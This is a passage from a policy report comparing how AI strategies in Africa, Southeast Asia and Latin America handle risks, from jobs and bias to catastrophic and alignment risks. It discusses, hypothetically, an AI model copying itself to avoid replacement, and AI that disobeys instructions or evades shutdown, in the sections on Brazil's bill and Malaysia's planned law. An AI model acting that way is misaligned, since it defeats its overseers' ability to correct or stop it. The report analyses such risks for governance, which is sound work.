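The study is careless in places. Its introduction mentions strategies from twelve countries, but its method section and table of scores list thirteen. The text puts Ethiopia among the countries most focused on adoption and praises South Africa for its attention to governance, but Ethiopia's strategy scores higher on safety than South Africa's. This may be because the text mixes speeches with strategies, since South Africa does better on speeches.

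A more serious problem is that Iluobe and Selvan report no check by a second coder. In such studies, two people usually score the same documents separately and publish how often they agreed. Without that, nobody can tell whether another reader would have scored Ghana medium instead of medium-high. The finding on development is more reliable, because all 13 countries have the same score and a few disagreements would not change the overall pattern. The gap between Morocco and Senegal is probably reliable too.

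Their finding on structural risk is harder to check. They meant the safety score to distinguish proximate from structural concerns, but the published scores only run from low to high, and they quote no passages from the strategies. They write in the findings that structural issues receive little attention, but in the conclusion that these risks seemingly receive none. Kenya's strategy contradicts the second claim because it names platform power and data colonialism. Both fit the two researchers' definition of structural safety, since platform power is a concentration of power in a few corporations and data colonialism is a form of dependence on them.

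The weaker version is still plausible. Iluobe and Selvan thank people at a 2026 conference of effective altruists, a movement that gives a lot of weight to the long-run dangers of AI. Readers with that interest are unlikely to miss a long passage on the subject, although they may also set a high bar for what counts as real engagement. Iluobe and Selvan looked only at governments that have a strategy or framework, or had spoken publicly about AI, and most African countries have no strategy.

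### What the 26.8% figure counts

Segun and colleagues report that only 26.8% of the African countries measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. The figure comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, a survey of 138 countries covering 19 subjects, which found such activity in 11 of the 41 African countries it assessed. If the continent's other 13 countries had none, Africa's share would be about 20%.

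The index counted a country among the 11 if it had any one of three kinds of evidence, namely government frameworks, government actions or the work of non-state actors. A charity or university could therefore have qualified its country even if the government had done nothing. Only Kenya had all three. Part of its evidence was a passage in its Digital Masterplan saying that AI systems must work safely and predictably before they are widely deployed, but the passage left it to a future AI plan to ensure this.

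The index's data are also old. They date from November 2021 to November 2023, before the African Union's strategy, Nigeria's draft and Kenya's finished strategy. Segun and colleagues point out that the index missed South Africa's 2024 policy framework, which calls for ways to identify and reduce AI risks. The low threshold makes the figure too generous and the old data make it too harsh. There is no good way to tell which error is larger, so the figure works best as a baseline for 2023.

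Even so, the two African studies agree on which countries to watch. Segun and colleagues single out Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Rwanda, and all four score at least medium-high on Iluobe and Selvan's scale. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the research community is small. Jonathan Shock, one of Segun's co-authors, also commented on Iluobe and Selvan's later study.

Segun and colleagues also note that very few African governments discuss military AI in their strategies, although Kenya hosted a regional consultation on the subject. They add that the continental strategy lists the safety and security of AI systems as the eleventh of its 15 areas for action, but has little on technical measures such as tools for detecting misinformation. Other policies may still cover a risk that a strategy omits. For example, a government may leave privacy out of its AI strategy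 because it already has a data protection law, as 36 of the continent's 54 countries do by their count.

### Southeast Asian policy texts

The closest study for Southeast Asia is *AI risks and governance in Southeast Asia* (Roupakia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by a Cambridge group. It reviews the AI policies of eight countries and of ASEAN as they stood in March 2025. It rates each on eight points, including fairness, transparency, environmental effects, security and bans on dangerous uses, using four levels from "fully addressed" to "not addressed".

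None of the eight countries had banned the use of AI for mass surveillance, social scoring (rating citizens on their behaviour) or sorting people by their faces or voices. Yet every ASEAN member had adopted UNESCO's 2021 recommendation, which calls for bans on the first two. Most policies also had no procedure for overriding, repairing or withdrawing a system that behaves dangerously. Singapore's framework was the most detailed on human intervention. Most governments treated bias as a fault in the data, to be fixed with more varied data sets, and paid less attention to who builds the systems.

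ASEAN's documents did better than most national ones, especially on safety, transparency and the environment. This makes sense because they are voluntary, and governments can easily agree to high standards that nobody will enforce. But the documents do not cover the imbalance of power between global technology companies and local firms, or companies that take data from a population without giving much back. These omissions suit the companies that commented on the draft ASEAN guide, but most national policies also have little on these subjects, so there is no need to assume that the companies removed anything.

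Indonesia is the main exception. In its 2020 strategy, the government worried about multinational companies dominating the market and shutting out local start-ups, and it wanted the state to have access to strategic data. The Philippine roadmap of 2021 also noted that large companies get more value out of data than small ones, but it proposed a commercial remedy, encouraging "full extraction of value from datasets".

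The Cambridge group rated the Philippines and Vietnam lowest on transparency, finding only general statements. However, it used the Philippines' 2021 roadmap rather than the 2024 second edition, and its ratings predate both Vietnam's AI law and the Philippine executive order. On the Global Index on Responsible AI, the Philippines scored 35.5, second in ASEAN to Singapore's 53.8, with Vietnam just behind. The index counts activity by people outside government, while the Cambridge group read only official documents, so a country with an active civil society and thin official texts will do well on the index and poorly in the group's ratings.

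The Cambridge group's questions also limited what it could find. It drew them largely from feminist research on AI and from the ethical principles of UNESCO and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. The questions cover inclusion and human rights well, but none of the eight points is about lost jobs or disinformation. A low rating therefore doesn't mean that a government ignored those risks.

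*AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025), published by the Brookings Institution and the non-profit AI Safety Asia, draws on desk research and six roundtables held between September 2024 and March 2025, with more than 30 panellists from all 11 Southeast Asian countries. The report is a good guide to what officials and experts say worries them. Because the researchers did not code any texts, it is a poor guide to how much space a strategy gives each worry.

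Concerns differ by country. In the Philippines, officials are most aware of job losses because so many people work in outsourcing. Vietnam concentrates on data protection and cybersecurity, which Chua and colleagues attribute to its difficult geopolitical position. In Myanmar and Timor-Leste, discussion focuses on using AI for existing development problems and on misinformation, deepfakes and cybercrime. Malaysia sees AI mainly as a way to become a high-income country. Across the region, governments tend to include AI policy in their digital economy plans, while safety "takes a backseat".

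Chua and colleagues separate societal risks, such as job losses and misinformation, from catastrophic ones, such as the collapse of civilisation. This distinction differs from the one between proximate and structural safety. For example, a few companies slowly gaining control over a country's economy would be a structural risk but not necessarily catastrophic.

Public concern and government action are closest on privacy. In a 2021 poll cited by the Cambridge group, 60% of Southeast Asians worried about theft of their data, 59% about what companies do with it and 44% about what governments do with it. Most ASEAN countries already had data protection laws or have passed them since. But in Malaysia, Brunei and Singapore, the main law does not apply to public agencies, which follow separate rules. The poll predates ChatGPT, so it can't show whether people have since become more worried about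 something else.

### Latin American strategies

The closest comparable study for Latin America is global. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, searched 205 countries and territories, found 95 national strategies and coded 74 of them, including Latin American ones, for their goals, methods and principles. Governments supported AI research in 71 of the 74 and ethical use in 68. They differed much more on human rights, public participation and diversity. Almost any government will endorse ethical AI, so its endorsement is very weak evidence of which harms it had in mind. Faveri and Bhasin did not code for specific risks, and their main regional comparisons are for Africa, the EU and the Nordic and Baltic countries.

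An earlier study, *Artificial Intelligence Landscape in South America*, examined strategies in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Peru and found that each was part of a wider digitisation plan. That resembles the pattern in Southeast Asia. Applying Iluobe and Selvan's four scores to the outlines and budgets of three recent strategies gives a rough comparison with Africa.

| | Tone | Development | Safety | Depth | Reason for the safety score |
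|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, AI plan (2024) | Enthusiastic | High | Low to medium | Substantive | One of five areas is regulation and governance, with under 1% of the money |
| Chile, revised policy (2024) | Instrumental | High | Medium-high | Substantive | One of three areas is governance and ethics |
| Colombia, AI policy (2025) | Instrumental | High | Medium-high | Substantive | Two of six areas are ethics and risk mitigation |

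Brazil's safety score depends on whether the scorer uses the plan's section headings, which suggest a medium, or its budget, which suggests a low. The government proposed to spend about 23 billion reais over four years, with nearly 14 billion for innovation in companies and about 100 million for regulation and governance. The budget may understate how seriously officials take regulation, because regulation costs less than supercomputers and Brazil was also writing a separate AI law at the time. The scores for all three countries are less reliable than the African ones because they come from section headings and spending, without a line-by-line reading or a second coder. They still suggest that development comes first in Latin America too.

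Naming a risk in a strategy doesn't mean acting on it. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Modelo de referencia para políticas de IA en el sector público* quotes a 2025 index of AI in the region, which found "mucho plan y poca acción" (much planning and little action).

Bills record specific risks better than strategies do. *Latin America and the Caribbean*, by CNTI, a research centre on news and technology, sorts the region's AI legislation by subject. It counts 48 measures on transparency and accountability, 43 on data protection and privacy, 39 on discrimination and bias, and 18 on copyright. One measure can cover several subjects, and CNTI focuses on journalism, so it had less reason to count rules about work. Some bills go further than any of the region's strategies could. An Argentine bill would sort AI into four levels of risk, the highest of them "unacceptable", and require an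 assessment of every system before it goes on the market, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative Table* (2025).

Researchers in the region also worry about depending on systems that others design. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) draws on an analysis of gender bias for the UN Development Programme, in which researchers complained that "even when the AI speaks Spanish, it thinks in English", because most of its training data is in English or Chinese. It also describes a woman in Brazil whom the authorities wrongly accused during Carnival after facial recognition misidentified her. These examples of bias and dependence come from researchers and do not show that governments raise the same concerns in their strategies.

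### Five risks in three regions

| Risk | Africa | Southeast Asia | Latin America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Common in strategies | Strongest in the Philippines | Little systematic evidence |
| Disinformation | Common in strategies | Strongest in Myanmar and Timor-Leste | Contested in Brazil's AI bill |
| Privacy | Common in strategies | Common, with data protection laws in most countries | Common in bills |
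| Bias | Common in strategies | Common, mostly as a data problem | Common in bills |
| Dependence on foreign firms | Kenya, rare elsewhere | Indonesia, rare elsewhere | Common in research, less clear in strategies |

Strategies in all three regions name privacy and bias. Both are in UNESCO's recommendation and in most lists of ethical principles, so a ministry can include them without doing its own research. They also fit existing laws in many countries. Naming them is therefore weak evidence that a government has thought about its own situation.

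Jobs are a better test because the danger differs from country to country. Kenya's outsourcing association counts almost two million digital workers, more than the Philippine outsourcing industry employed in 2023. Both governments discuss lost jobs, as do business groups. *Oportunidades y riesgos relacionados con la IA* (2026), a presentation from Colombia's construction chamber, Camacol, lists unexpected harm to jobs under "side effects". But naming the risk doesn't mean accepting rules on employers. Business leaders in the Philippines mainly proposed training, and Brazil's industry lobby opposed worker protections.

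Politicians worry about disinformation partly because it often targets them, but they disagree on how to respond, as the dispute over Brazil's AI bill showed. People outside Brazil also fear censorship. Segun and colleagues describe how the Nigerian government sought access to Twitter's systems so that it could delete posts, which shows that a government can use the fight against disinformation to silence its critics.

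Dependence on foreign firms is the risk most likely to put a government in conflict with the companies that advise it, and few governments give it much space. Kenya's strategy does, though it came out the year after Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a one-billion-dollar digital investment there. Any influence the companies gained from the investment did not keep platform power out of the strategy. Newer strategies may say more about dependence, since Faveri and Bhasin find that governments revising their plans now give more weight to computing power and control over national data. Concern about dependence does not always lead to stricter rules. In Brazil, the industry confederation CNI used it to argue for less regulation.

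## Whether catastrophic and alignment risks appear

ASEAN and the African Union both mention catastrophic AI risks in regional documents. ASEAN's January 2025 guide on generative AI (ASEAN, 2025) explains the risks but gives no single body the job of dealing with them. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) puts the union's Commission in charge of Africa's part in debates about "existential risks" but does not explain the term. All ASEAN member states developed the guide together, and the African Union's Executive Council adopted the strategy, so a government whose own strategy leaves these risks out may still have accepted a regional text that mentions them.

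### Searching for the risks

The obvious method is to search each text, in its original language, for these terms: existential, catastrophic, loss of control, alignment, frontier, general or superhuman AI, systemic risk, and biological or chemical weapons. Each text then gets one of four grades for how it treats a risk: absent, mentioned, defined (it explains what would count as an example) or assigned (it gives a named body a related task).

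Word searches return false matches and miss relevant policies. The African Union's strategy has a table headed "AI Alignment with African Aspirations", which matches uses of AI to the union's development goals and does not address systems that pursue unintended goals. ASEAN uses "alignment" both for research on how AI behaves and for keeping in step with international standards bodies. A government can guard against loss of control without using the phrase, by requiring a way to override or withdraw a dangerous system. Roupakia and colleagues looked for such procedures in Southeast Asia and found few.

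"Absent" is the hardest grade to justify, since one sentence in an annex would overturn it. The table below therefore doesn't grade the strategies of Kenya, South Africa, Morocco, Indonesia, Chile, Colombia and Uruguay. Researchers have scored or summarised most of them, but a safety score doesn't show whether a strategy mentions a particular risk. The table covers seven other texts, some only through an official's account or a list of priorities.

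| Text | What it contains | Defined? | Assigned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN guide on generative AI (2025) | Weapons misuse, loss of control, misalignment | Yes | No single body |
| ASEAN roadmap (2025–2030) | Nothing in its priorities or lists of actions | — | — |
| African Union strategy (2024) | "Planetary and existential risks"; autonomous weapons | No | Yes, to the Commission |
| Brazil's AI bill (Senate text, 2024) | "Systemic risk" from general-purpose models | Yes, by effects on rights | Developers must test and document |
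| Malaysia's planned AI bill (minister's account, 2026) | AI that disobeys people or avoids shutdown | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text |
| Philippine framework (officials' account, April 2026) | Nothing among the risks officials listed | — | — |
| Nigeria's draft strategy (2024) | Nothing among the challenges in its introduction | — | — |

A dash means that the list has nothing to define or assign, not that the whole text is graded "absent."

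### ASEAN's definition

ASEAN's first guide, from 2024, listed six risks of generative AI, including false answers, deepfakes and bias. The 2025 guide recommends policies on those six. It also has a page headed "Frontier and Systemic Risks for Future Consideration", where ASEAN describes frontier risks as those surrounding the "use, controllability, and value-alignment" of highly advanced systems.

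The guide's paragraph on use comes closest to catastrophic risk. It describes how generative AI might give malicious people dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, with making biological weapons as an example. But the same paragraph includes scams and fake pornographic images, which were already common. "Frontier risk" in this guide therefore covers both catastrophic and everyday harms, and an official who read only the heading could take it to mean either.

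The drafters report that experts disagree about whether and when AI could escape human control, but that they broadly agree current technology can't. Bengio and colleagues reached a similar conclusion a year later.

ASEAN defines misalignment more narrowly than usual, limiting it to self-improving AI agents that work without human oversight and pursue goals in a way that harms people. The agent in the earlier experiment that ran to the coin's old position would not count, because it did not improve itself. Segun and colleagues define alignment as making a system's objectives and behaviour reliably match human intentions and values, which applies to any system, including those that banks already use. ASEAN's definition ties misalignment to systems that do not exist yet, which makes it easier to postpone dealing with the problem.

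Yet the same guide also covers ordinary alignment problems outside its page on frontier risks. The section on accountability notes that a system's results can differ from what its creators intended, and recommends testing for unforeseen behaviour. The section on safety describes two common alignment methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers people prefer. In Constitutional AI, another model does much of the judging, using criteria that people wrote.

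One of the guide's nine areas of recommendations is "Safety and Alignment Research & Development". ASEAN would bring researchers together to share their work and identify regional priorities, and national AI safety institutes could take part where they exist. The guide gets "defined" rather than "assigned" because its recommendations are for ASEAN-level policymakers, so they give no national ministry a task, and governments apply them voluntarily.

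The guide's advice on disclosure may matter more for frontier risk than the research recommendation. Most organisations in the region that use the largest models depend on foreign developers. PhoGPT, a Vietnamese model that ASEAN presents as a local success, has 3.7 billion parameters, and its makers did not intend it to compete with the largest commercial models. A hospital in Hanoi or an outsourcing firm in Manila can learn whether a foreign model has dangerous abilities only if the developer or an outside evaluator publishes test results.

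ASEAN suggests agreeing on what developers should disclose and compares this to food labels. But it adds at least four times that disclosure must leave room for trade secrets or other commercially sensitive information. A developer could cite this to keep its tests for weapons-related risks private. Some details of these tests are reasonable to withhold because they could help an attacker, but that is a different reason from protecting commercial secrets.

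ASEAN also has a roadmap for responsible AI from 2025 to 2030. The American aid agency USAID requested and funded it, and the contractor DAI produced it. It draws heavily on work by Access Partnership, the consultancy that worked with Google on the estimate of AI's value to the Philippines. The roadmap's eight priorities include training officials, supporting start-ups, building infrastructure and sharing data. Neither the priorities nor the tables of actions include weapons misuse, loss of control or misalignment, even for the countries it classes as advanced.

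The roadmap is meant to complement the guides, and its drafters may have left frontier risks to the generative AI guide, which had not yet been published. The omission is therefore not necessarily the consultancy's fault. The drafters also openly acknowledged commercial pressure, writing that governments in the region tend to rank responsible AI below projects that attract venture capital.

### The African Union's one clause

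The African Union did not include loss of control or biological and chemical weapons in its list of main risks, or in the section on safety and security.

The African Union's safety section begins by describing safe and secure systems narrowly, as ones that keep out unauthorised people, do not leak data, and have breaches detected and fixed quickly. Segun and colleagues would call this AI security, the protection of systems against interference, and treat safety as something broader. A model could meet the African Union's description and still give a user instructions for making a toxin.

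The drafters took their three kinds of threat (digital, political and physical) from an annex to a British government discussion paper on frontier AI. On military uses, they raised autonomous weapons and the danger that an AI system wrongly predicts a conflict. One side would then prepare for war, the other would respond, and the prediction would help bring about the fighting. This could cause harm on a very large scale, although it requires neither a frontier model nor a system that disobeys anyone.

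The clause on existential risks comes later, in the chapter on global governance. The Commission is to "coordinate and lead" Africa's participation in debates about AI governance and "future planetary and existential risks of AI". "Planetary" could refer to the climate, since the drafters worried elsewhere about the electricity and water that data centres use. "Existential" could mean human extinction, or a threat to the survival of African states or cultures, which is a concern throughout the strategy. The Bennett School (2025), at the University of Cambridge, says the African Union's AI documents cover existential threats, but very few words in the continental strategy support this.

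Even so, the clause gives the African Union Commission the lead on catastrophic risk. A diplomat who wants the Union to take a position can cite this instruction from its own ministers. However, the Commission's task is to take part in debates, and nobody has to assess the risks first.

Other parts of the strategy could support such an assessment, though they don't use the word "existential". The Commission is supposed to arrange African-led research on the short-, medium- and long-term risks of AI, and to designate a centre of excellence on AI safety and security. An independent ethics board for the region would review applications from research groups that want to build "novel, large-scale AI systems" with significant effects on African societies. The board somewhat resembles a licensing body for frontier models, but laboratories elsewhere, such as in California, have no reason to apply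 to it.

The strategy defines AI as systems that act "for the purpose of achieving a set of objectives identified by humans". Definitions like this are common and usually harmless, but a misaligned system's real objectives differ from the ones people identified. Anyone who writes rules based on this definition should check that the rules also cover such systems.

The drafters also cited a 2021 resolution by the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which called on states to maintain human control over AI and to make this a human rights principle. The resolution predates ChatGPT and was probably aimed more at machines making decisions about people than at systems escaping their operators, but a principle that humans must stay in control would apply to both. Governments that find talk of extinction far-fetched might accept a rule on loss of control in this form.

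The strategy runs from 2025 to 2030, and its 2027 review would be a good time to define the two undefined words.

### "Systemic risk" in Brazil's bill

"Systemic risk" is the least reliable of the search terms because policymakers use it for very different things.

| Where | What "systemic risk" refers to |
|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Effects of AI spreading through society, such as job losses |
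| ASEAN's 2025 guide | Long-term effects on jobs, privacy and the environment |
| The EU's AI Act | General-purpose models, presumed risky above a threshold of training computation |
| Brazil's AI bill | General-purpose and generative models that could seriously affect fundamental rights |

The African Union uses "system-level risks" in yet another sense, to mean bias and poor data protection. In Brazil and the EU, the term is close to frontier risk because it is used to single out powerful general-purpose models for extra duties. In the other texts, it mostly means what Iluobe and Selvan would call proximate harm.

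Brazil's bill requires developers to test models with systemic risk before releasing them commercially. Its definition of systemic risk doesn't mention weapons, but it covers a model that could help a small group make a deadly virus, because killing people affects their fundamental rights.

Loss of control fits Brazil's approach less well. Suppose a model copies itself to another computer during a test to avoid being replaced, and nobody is harmed. Under the EU's approach, the company would already have extra duties if it had used enough computing power to train the model. In Brazil, a regulator would have to argue that this behaviour could seriously affect people's rights. That argument would be reasonable if the model was going to run a power grid, but a developer could answer that a chatbot that copies itself threatens nobody's rights.

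The timing of the duties is also a difficulty, because they apply before commercial release and senators exempted research and testing. A developer that lost control of a model inside its own laboratory might therefore never become subject to the Brazilian rules. This gap matters less to Brazil than it would to the United States, because the leading laboratories are abroad and Brazilian law could not easily reach their internal tests.

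Still, one argument for Brazil's approach is that a court deciding whether a model was "misaligned" would depend on experts who disagree. The bill covers loss of control only through its consequences. The Chamber of Deputies could cover it more directly by adding one example to the definition.

### Malaysia, Nigeria and Morocco

Malaysia's planned AI Governance Bill is the clearest national example. The digital minister has promised that it will cover AI that acts against human instructions or avoids being shut down, which is a plain description of misalignment and loss of control. Unlike ASEAN's definition, this description also applies to existing systems, because an agent can ignore an instruction without improving itself. If the final bill only requires companies to keep an off switch, it will cover less than the minister described.

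In the Philippines, planning officials counted "misuse" among the risks of AI. The term could include weapons, but the example they gave was harm to women and children. House Bill 13 would ban autonomous weapons.

The draft *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* (2024) from Nigeria's communications ministry, FMCIDE, opens with four challenges: ethics, algorithmic transparency, privacy and job losses. It also has an eight-page chapter on risks and how to reduce them. One idea in the introduction concerns structural safety. The ministry wrote that the nations that lead in applying AI "will rule the emerging world", and that this could create a hierarchy that others may never break into. People who worry about AI concentrating power make a similar prediction, usually to argue for restraint, but the ministry used it to argue for moving quickly.

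The reference list in the *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published in September 2025 by Nigeria's information technology agency, NITDA, suggests which sources informed its discussion of risk. If the references are numbered in order of citation, the last few probably belong to that discussion. They include an American framework for managing AI risks, a KPMG survey, a McKinsey page on unintended consequences and a World Economic Forum article on the biggest risks to businesses. These sources cover much more about protecting companies that use AI than about biological weapons. Buza and Taha (2026), who reviewed Nigeria's AI governance with the group AI Safety Nigeria, report that the country still had no AI law in August 2026 but was considering several proposals, so legislators could still address risks that the strategy leaves out.

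Morocco's reputation for emphasising the risks of advanced AI comes from one sentence by Iluobe and Selvan, who write that it has done so more than any other African country, both in its policy framework and in public statements. As evidence they point to their table of speeches, where Morocco's tone is cautious and its safety score is high. Morocco is also the only country whose speeches score below "high" on development.

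But their scores don't separate advanced AI from other subjects, so a government could score high by talking only about bias and privacy. They class Morocco among the "governance advocates", whose defining concerns are ethics, regulation, inclusion and responsible deployment. They quote no Moroccan official on loss of control, superhuman AI or weapons. The closest the African Union's strategy comes to Moroccan wording is the title of a report from Morocco's Royal Institute for Strategic Studies, which describes trusted AI as "a lever for change in favour of accelerated development". That title frames AI as an opportunity, but one title is weak evidence of what Moroccan ministers think.

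Another reason for caution is that Iluobe and Selvan's use of "structural" leans towards politics. Their definition of structural safety includes misaligned AI, but when they connect the category to an existing catalogue of AI risks, their examples are the centralisation of power and the failure of governance. Morocco may therefore have impressed them with its political concerns. Their claim about Morocco is plausible, but it needs a supporting quotation.

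### Business seats and silence

Of the two regional texts, the one with more companies behind it covers catastrophic risks more fully, the opposite of what we would expect if business influence kept those risks out of policy. The 2025 ASEAN guide has the fullest definition of them, and the partners of the working group behind it include companies such as Microsoft and Google, according to *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance*, a page from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA. The African Union's text mentions the risks in one clause without defining them, and its acknowledgements list the Union's own officials, regional bodies, UN agencies and a few individual experts, but no companies.

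The contrast doesn't prove that companies help, either. ASEAN was writing about generative AI, the technology that raised most of these fears, while the African Union had to cover uses of AI from farming to museums. ASEAN also wrote later, after more international discussion of frontier AI.

The published list of contributors to Nigeria's strategy has 151 entries, and 22 of them are people from five large technology companies: seven from Huawei, five each from Microsoft and Meta, three from Amazon and two from Google. About 50 come from universities. The list also includes Fola Adeleke, a co-author of Segun's paper on AI safety, and Chinasa Okolo, who has written on safety in both Africa and Southeast Asia. The ministry therefore had access to people who know the subject, but the list doesn't show whether anyone's comments changed the text. Iluobe and Selvan gave the strategy a high score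 for safety in general.

The draft has better evidence of influence. To explain how Nigeria should set its priorities, the ministry cited *AI Sprinters*, a report by Google, which sells cloud services. The report recommends that developing countries adopt cloud-first policies everywhere, train people, modernise data systems and support "AI-enabling regulation". The ministry wrote that the report's considerations would "guide the Nigerian AI strategy". None of the four recommendations is about the dangers of AI, so a ministry that took its agenda from them would have little reason to raise frontier risks. But the ministry also cited PwC, McKinsey, the IMF and The Future Society, and it wanted better infrastructure anyway.

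Looking only for omitted words may also miss what companies want. A paragraph about biological weapons in a voluntary guide places no burden on a developer and may even make its product seem impressive, whereas duties to test, disclose or delay release would burden it. The ASEAN guide's repeated protection of commercial secrets is therefore a better place to look for business influence than its page on frontier risks.

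A fair test would compare strategies from countries with business-heavy councils against strategies from countries without them. Even a complete set of twelve texts would settle little. Suppose six came from each group, and five of the six from countries with business-heavy councils did not mention catastrophic risk, compared with two of the other six. If councils made no difference and the seven omissions were spread across the texts at random, a gap at least that large in either direction would still occur about one time in four. Only an almost perfect split, such as six against one, would be hard to attribute to chance.

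The real cases are weaker evidence, because governments copy one another and share advisers, so twelve strategies are not twelve independent decisions. Smart Africa announced the Africa AI Council in February 2025, seven months after the African Union adopted its strategy, so the company executives on the council can't have shaped that text. Brazil's AI bill came from jurists and senators.

### Whether richer countries do better

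Rich countries' AI strategies don't necessarily address catastrophic or alignment risks. The African Union's drafters counted 67 countries that wrote national AI strategies between 2017 and 2023, and found that these "largely" deal with private-sector capabilities, competitiveness, research and skills. Their summary doesn't separate rich countries from poor ones, leaves room for exceptions, and stops at 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release. Faveri and Bhasin studied 74 strategies more thoroughly but did not code for specific risks.

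Singapore is a useful comparison because it tests AI systems and has a stronger technology regulator than its neighbours. Its contribution to ASEAN's guide was Project Moonshot, a free tool that runs standard tests on language models and automates red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. ASEAN's description covers harmful content, cultural fit and reports that non-specialists can read. These features matter to a company launching a chatbot, but they do not show whether a model could evade its operators.

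Canada does somewhat better, because its new council's mandate includes advice on making AI safer and two council members work on frontier safety. However, a council's mandate is separate from a strategy's text.

High-income governments have mostly addressed frontier risk in documents other than growth plans. Britain wrote the discussion paper that the African Union borrowed from. The G7 produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which ASEAN recommends as a model. The EU put its rules on systemic risk into a law. Comparing a Philippine growth plan with any of these would be unfair, because Britain's or Canada's growth plans might mention frontier risk just as little.

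It is better to compare countries' full sets of policies, because a rich country whose economic strategy omits catastrophic risk may have a law, a testing institute or a summit declaration that covers it. Nigeria has no AI law, and the African Union's clause on existential risks would have to fill the same role for all its members, including those without their own strategy.

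## Why governments put opportunity first

Leaders in Africa and Southeast Asia have told the public not to let fear of AI hold their countries back. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, called slumber a bigger worry than AI, presumably meaning that other countries might get ahead. According to the African Union, he had called AI "the engine of transformation" in May 2025 and spoken of choosing not to remain "passive consumers of imported innovation".

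Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, took a similar line at the launch of AI Malaysia Berhad in July 2026. "We cannot reject AI because of these risks," he said, as GovInsider reported. *Malaysia must balance AI progress with human values, home-grown capabilities*, in People Matters, reports that he spoke most about the danger of technology eroding religion, culture and moral values, which he thought would be especially harmful in a multiracial country. He does not mention weapons or loss of control in the press accounts of his speech. The African Union's continental strategy includes a similar category, risks to African values.

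Speeches are better evidence of what leaders want people to hear than of why a strategy omits something. The omissions have at least five possible explanations, and several could apply to the same government.

### Scarce resources

A government that can't keep its hospitals lit has more urgent things to pay for than AI safety research. Iluobe and Selvan quote Tony Elumelu, a Nigerian banker whose group also owns power stations, as saying in 2025 that Africa "should not even talk about AI" while people lack electricity. Kwarkye, who has studied the AI policies of Ghana and Rwanda, also lists power shortages among the obstacles to using AI widely.

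Caution about AI can do harm. *New Global Governance Window*, an essay on AI and global inequality, describes a "risk of social injustice from inaction" when people in need go without AI tools that could help distribute vaccines or raise crop yields. A ministry with three people working on AI can reasonably put all three on tools like these.

On this view, Iluobe and Selvan write, safety is like a luxury good, which people buy once they have met their basic needs. They see some merit in the idea but argue that governments can't wait until they are richer to deal with disinformation, misuse of surveillance and lost jobs, because these problems have already arrived. They add that early choices are hard to reverse, because once a country has settled on its infrastructure, technical standards and suppliers, a later government will have fewer options.

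The first reply works for disinformation but not for catastrophic risk, which nobody in Addis Ababa or Nairobi has yet experienced. The second reply covers more risks, because a ministry with a lawyer but no laboratory can still ask for incident reports or the right to change supplier when it signs a contract.

The idea that safety is a luxury for rich countries also fits the African scores badly. Ethiopia and Rwanda are much poorer than Egypt, yet their strategies score medium-high on safety while Egypt's scores low. Poverty can explain why a ministry has no safety staff, but rich governments put opportunity first too. When Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, announced his AI council, he acknowledged concerns about jobs, misinformation and ethics but said that "fear cannot be Singapore's response" (Must Share News, *Fear cannot be S'pore's response*, 2026). Britain launched an AI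 Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, although a poll by the Tony Blair Institute and Ipsos found that 39% of British adults saw AI as a risk to the economy and only 20% as an opportunity.

Taken literally, Elumelu's argument would also mean postponing spending on AI. Governments rarely draw that conclusion, because they hope AI will let them skip stages of development, as mobile phones let many countries do without landlines.

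### Harm that people can see

Near-term harms from AI have victims who complain. If a bank's software wrongly rejects someone, that person can go to a regulator, and existing laws on privacy or discrimination may already apply. Politicians also have reason to worry about deepfakes of themselves. Extreme risks are uncertain and have no victims yet, and no ministry is responsible for them. Even an official who takes them seriously may not know what to write into a regulation.

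Talking more about the risk of human extinction from AI may not make voters care about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that people react badly to such warnings, partly because they avoid reminders of death, and that prominent warnings have not clearly raised public interest in regulating AI. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that in a mid-2026 poll of 3,008 registered American voters, 27% thought AI was likely to lead to human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Politicians in the Philippines or Nigeria have little reason to expect the subject to win them more votes than it would win American politicians.

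Still, people outside rich countries may worry about extreme risks more than their governments do. The research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam. *AI becomes a top global concern*, by Zhang and Johnson, reports that just over a third ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years, and that many described AI that "takes control". The article doesn't break down those answers by country, so the fear could come mostly from the richer countries polled.

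Malaysia's planned AI bill is supposed to cover AI that avoids being shut down, although no such system is publicly known to have harmed anyone there. Officials can act on a risk that has not yet caused visible harm once someone turns it into a requirement that can be written into law.

### Leaving it to the countries that build the models

*The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, written by the Oxford research centre GovAI shortly before the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, opposes the argument for limiting coordination to a few countries. According to that argument, a few countries make most of the advanced AI that everyone uses, so coordination among them is enough to reduce most of the danger, and small groups of similar countries agree faster.

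*The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* (LaForge, 2024) reports that 101 of 109 important machine learning models came from the United States, Western Europe or China. Iluobe and Selvan cite an estimate that Africa produces less than 0.5% of the world's machine learning and language models. Given these figures, a Kenyan official could fairly conclude that California should deal with the risks of the models built there.

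The fullest reply comes from Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program, a Kenyan group that works on AI safety. By "highly capable AI" they mean systems that can do economically valuable work at or above human level, which they expected within five to ten years. They describe six ways in which it could hurt poorer countries in particular:

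- **Economy:** companies automate the office work they now send abroad and later, with better robots, factory work too. Countries that compete on cheap labour then lose export income.
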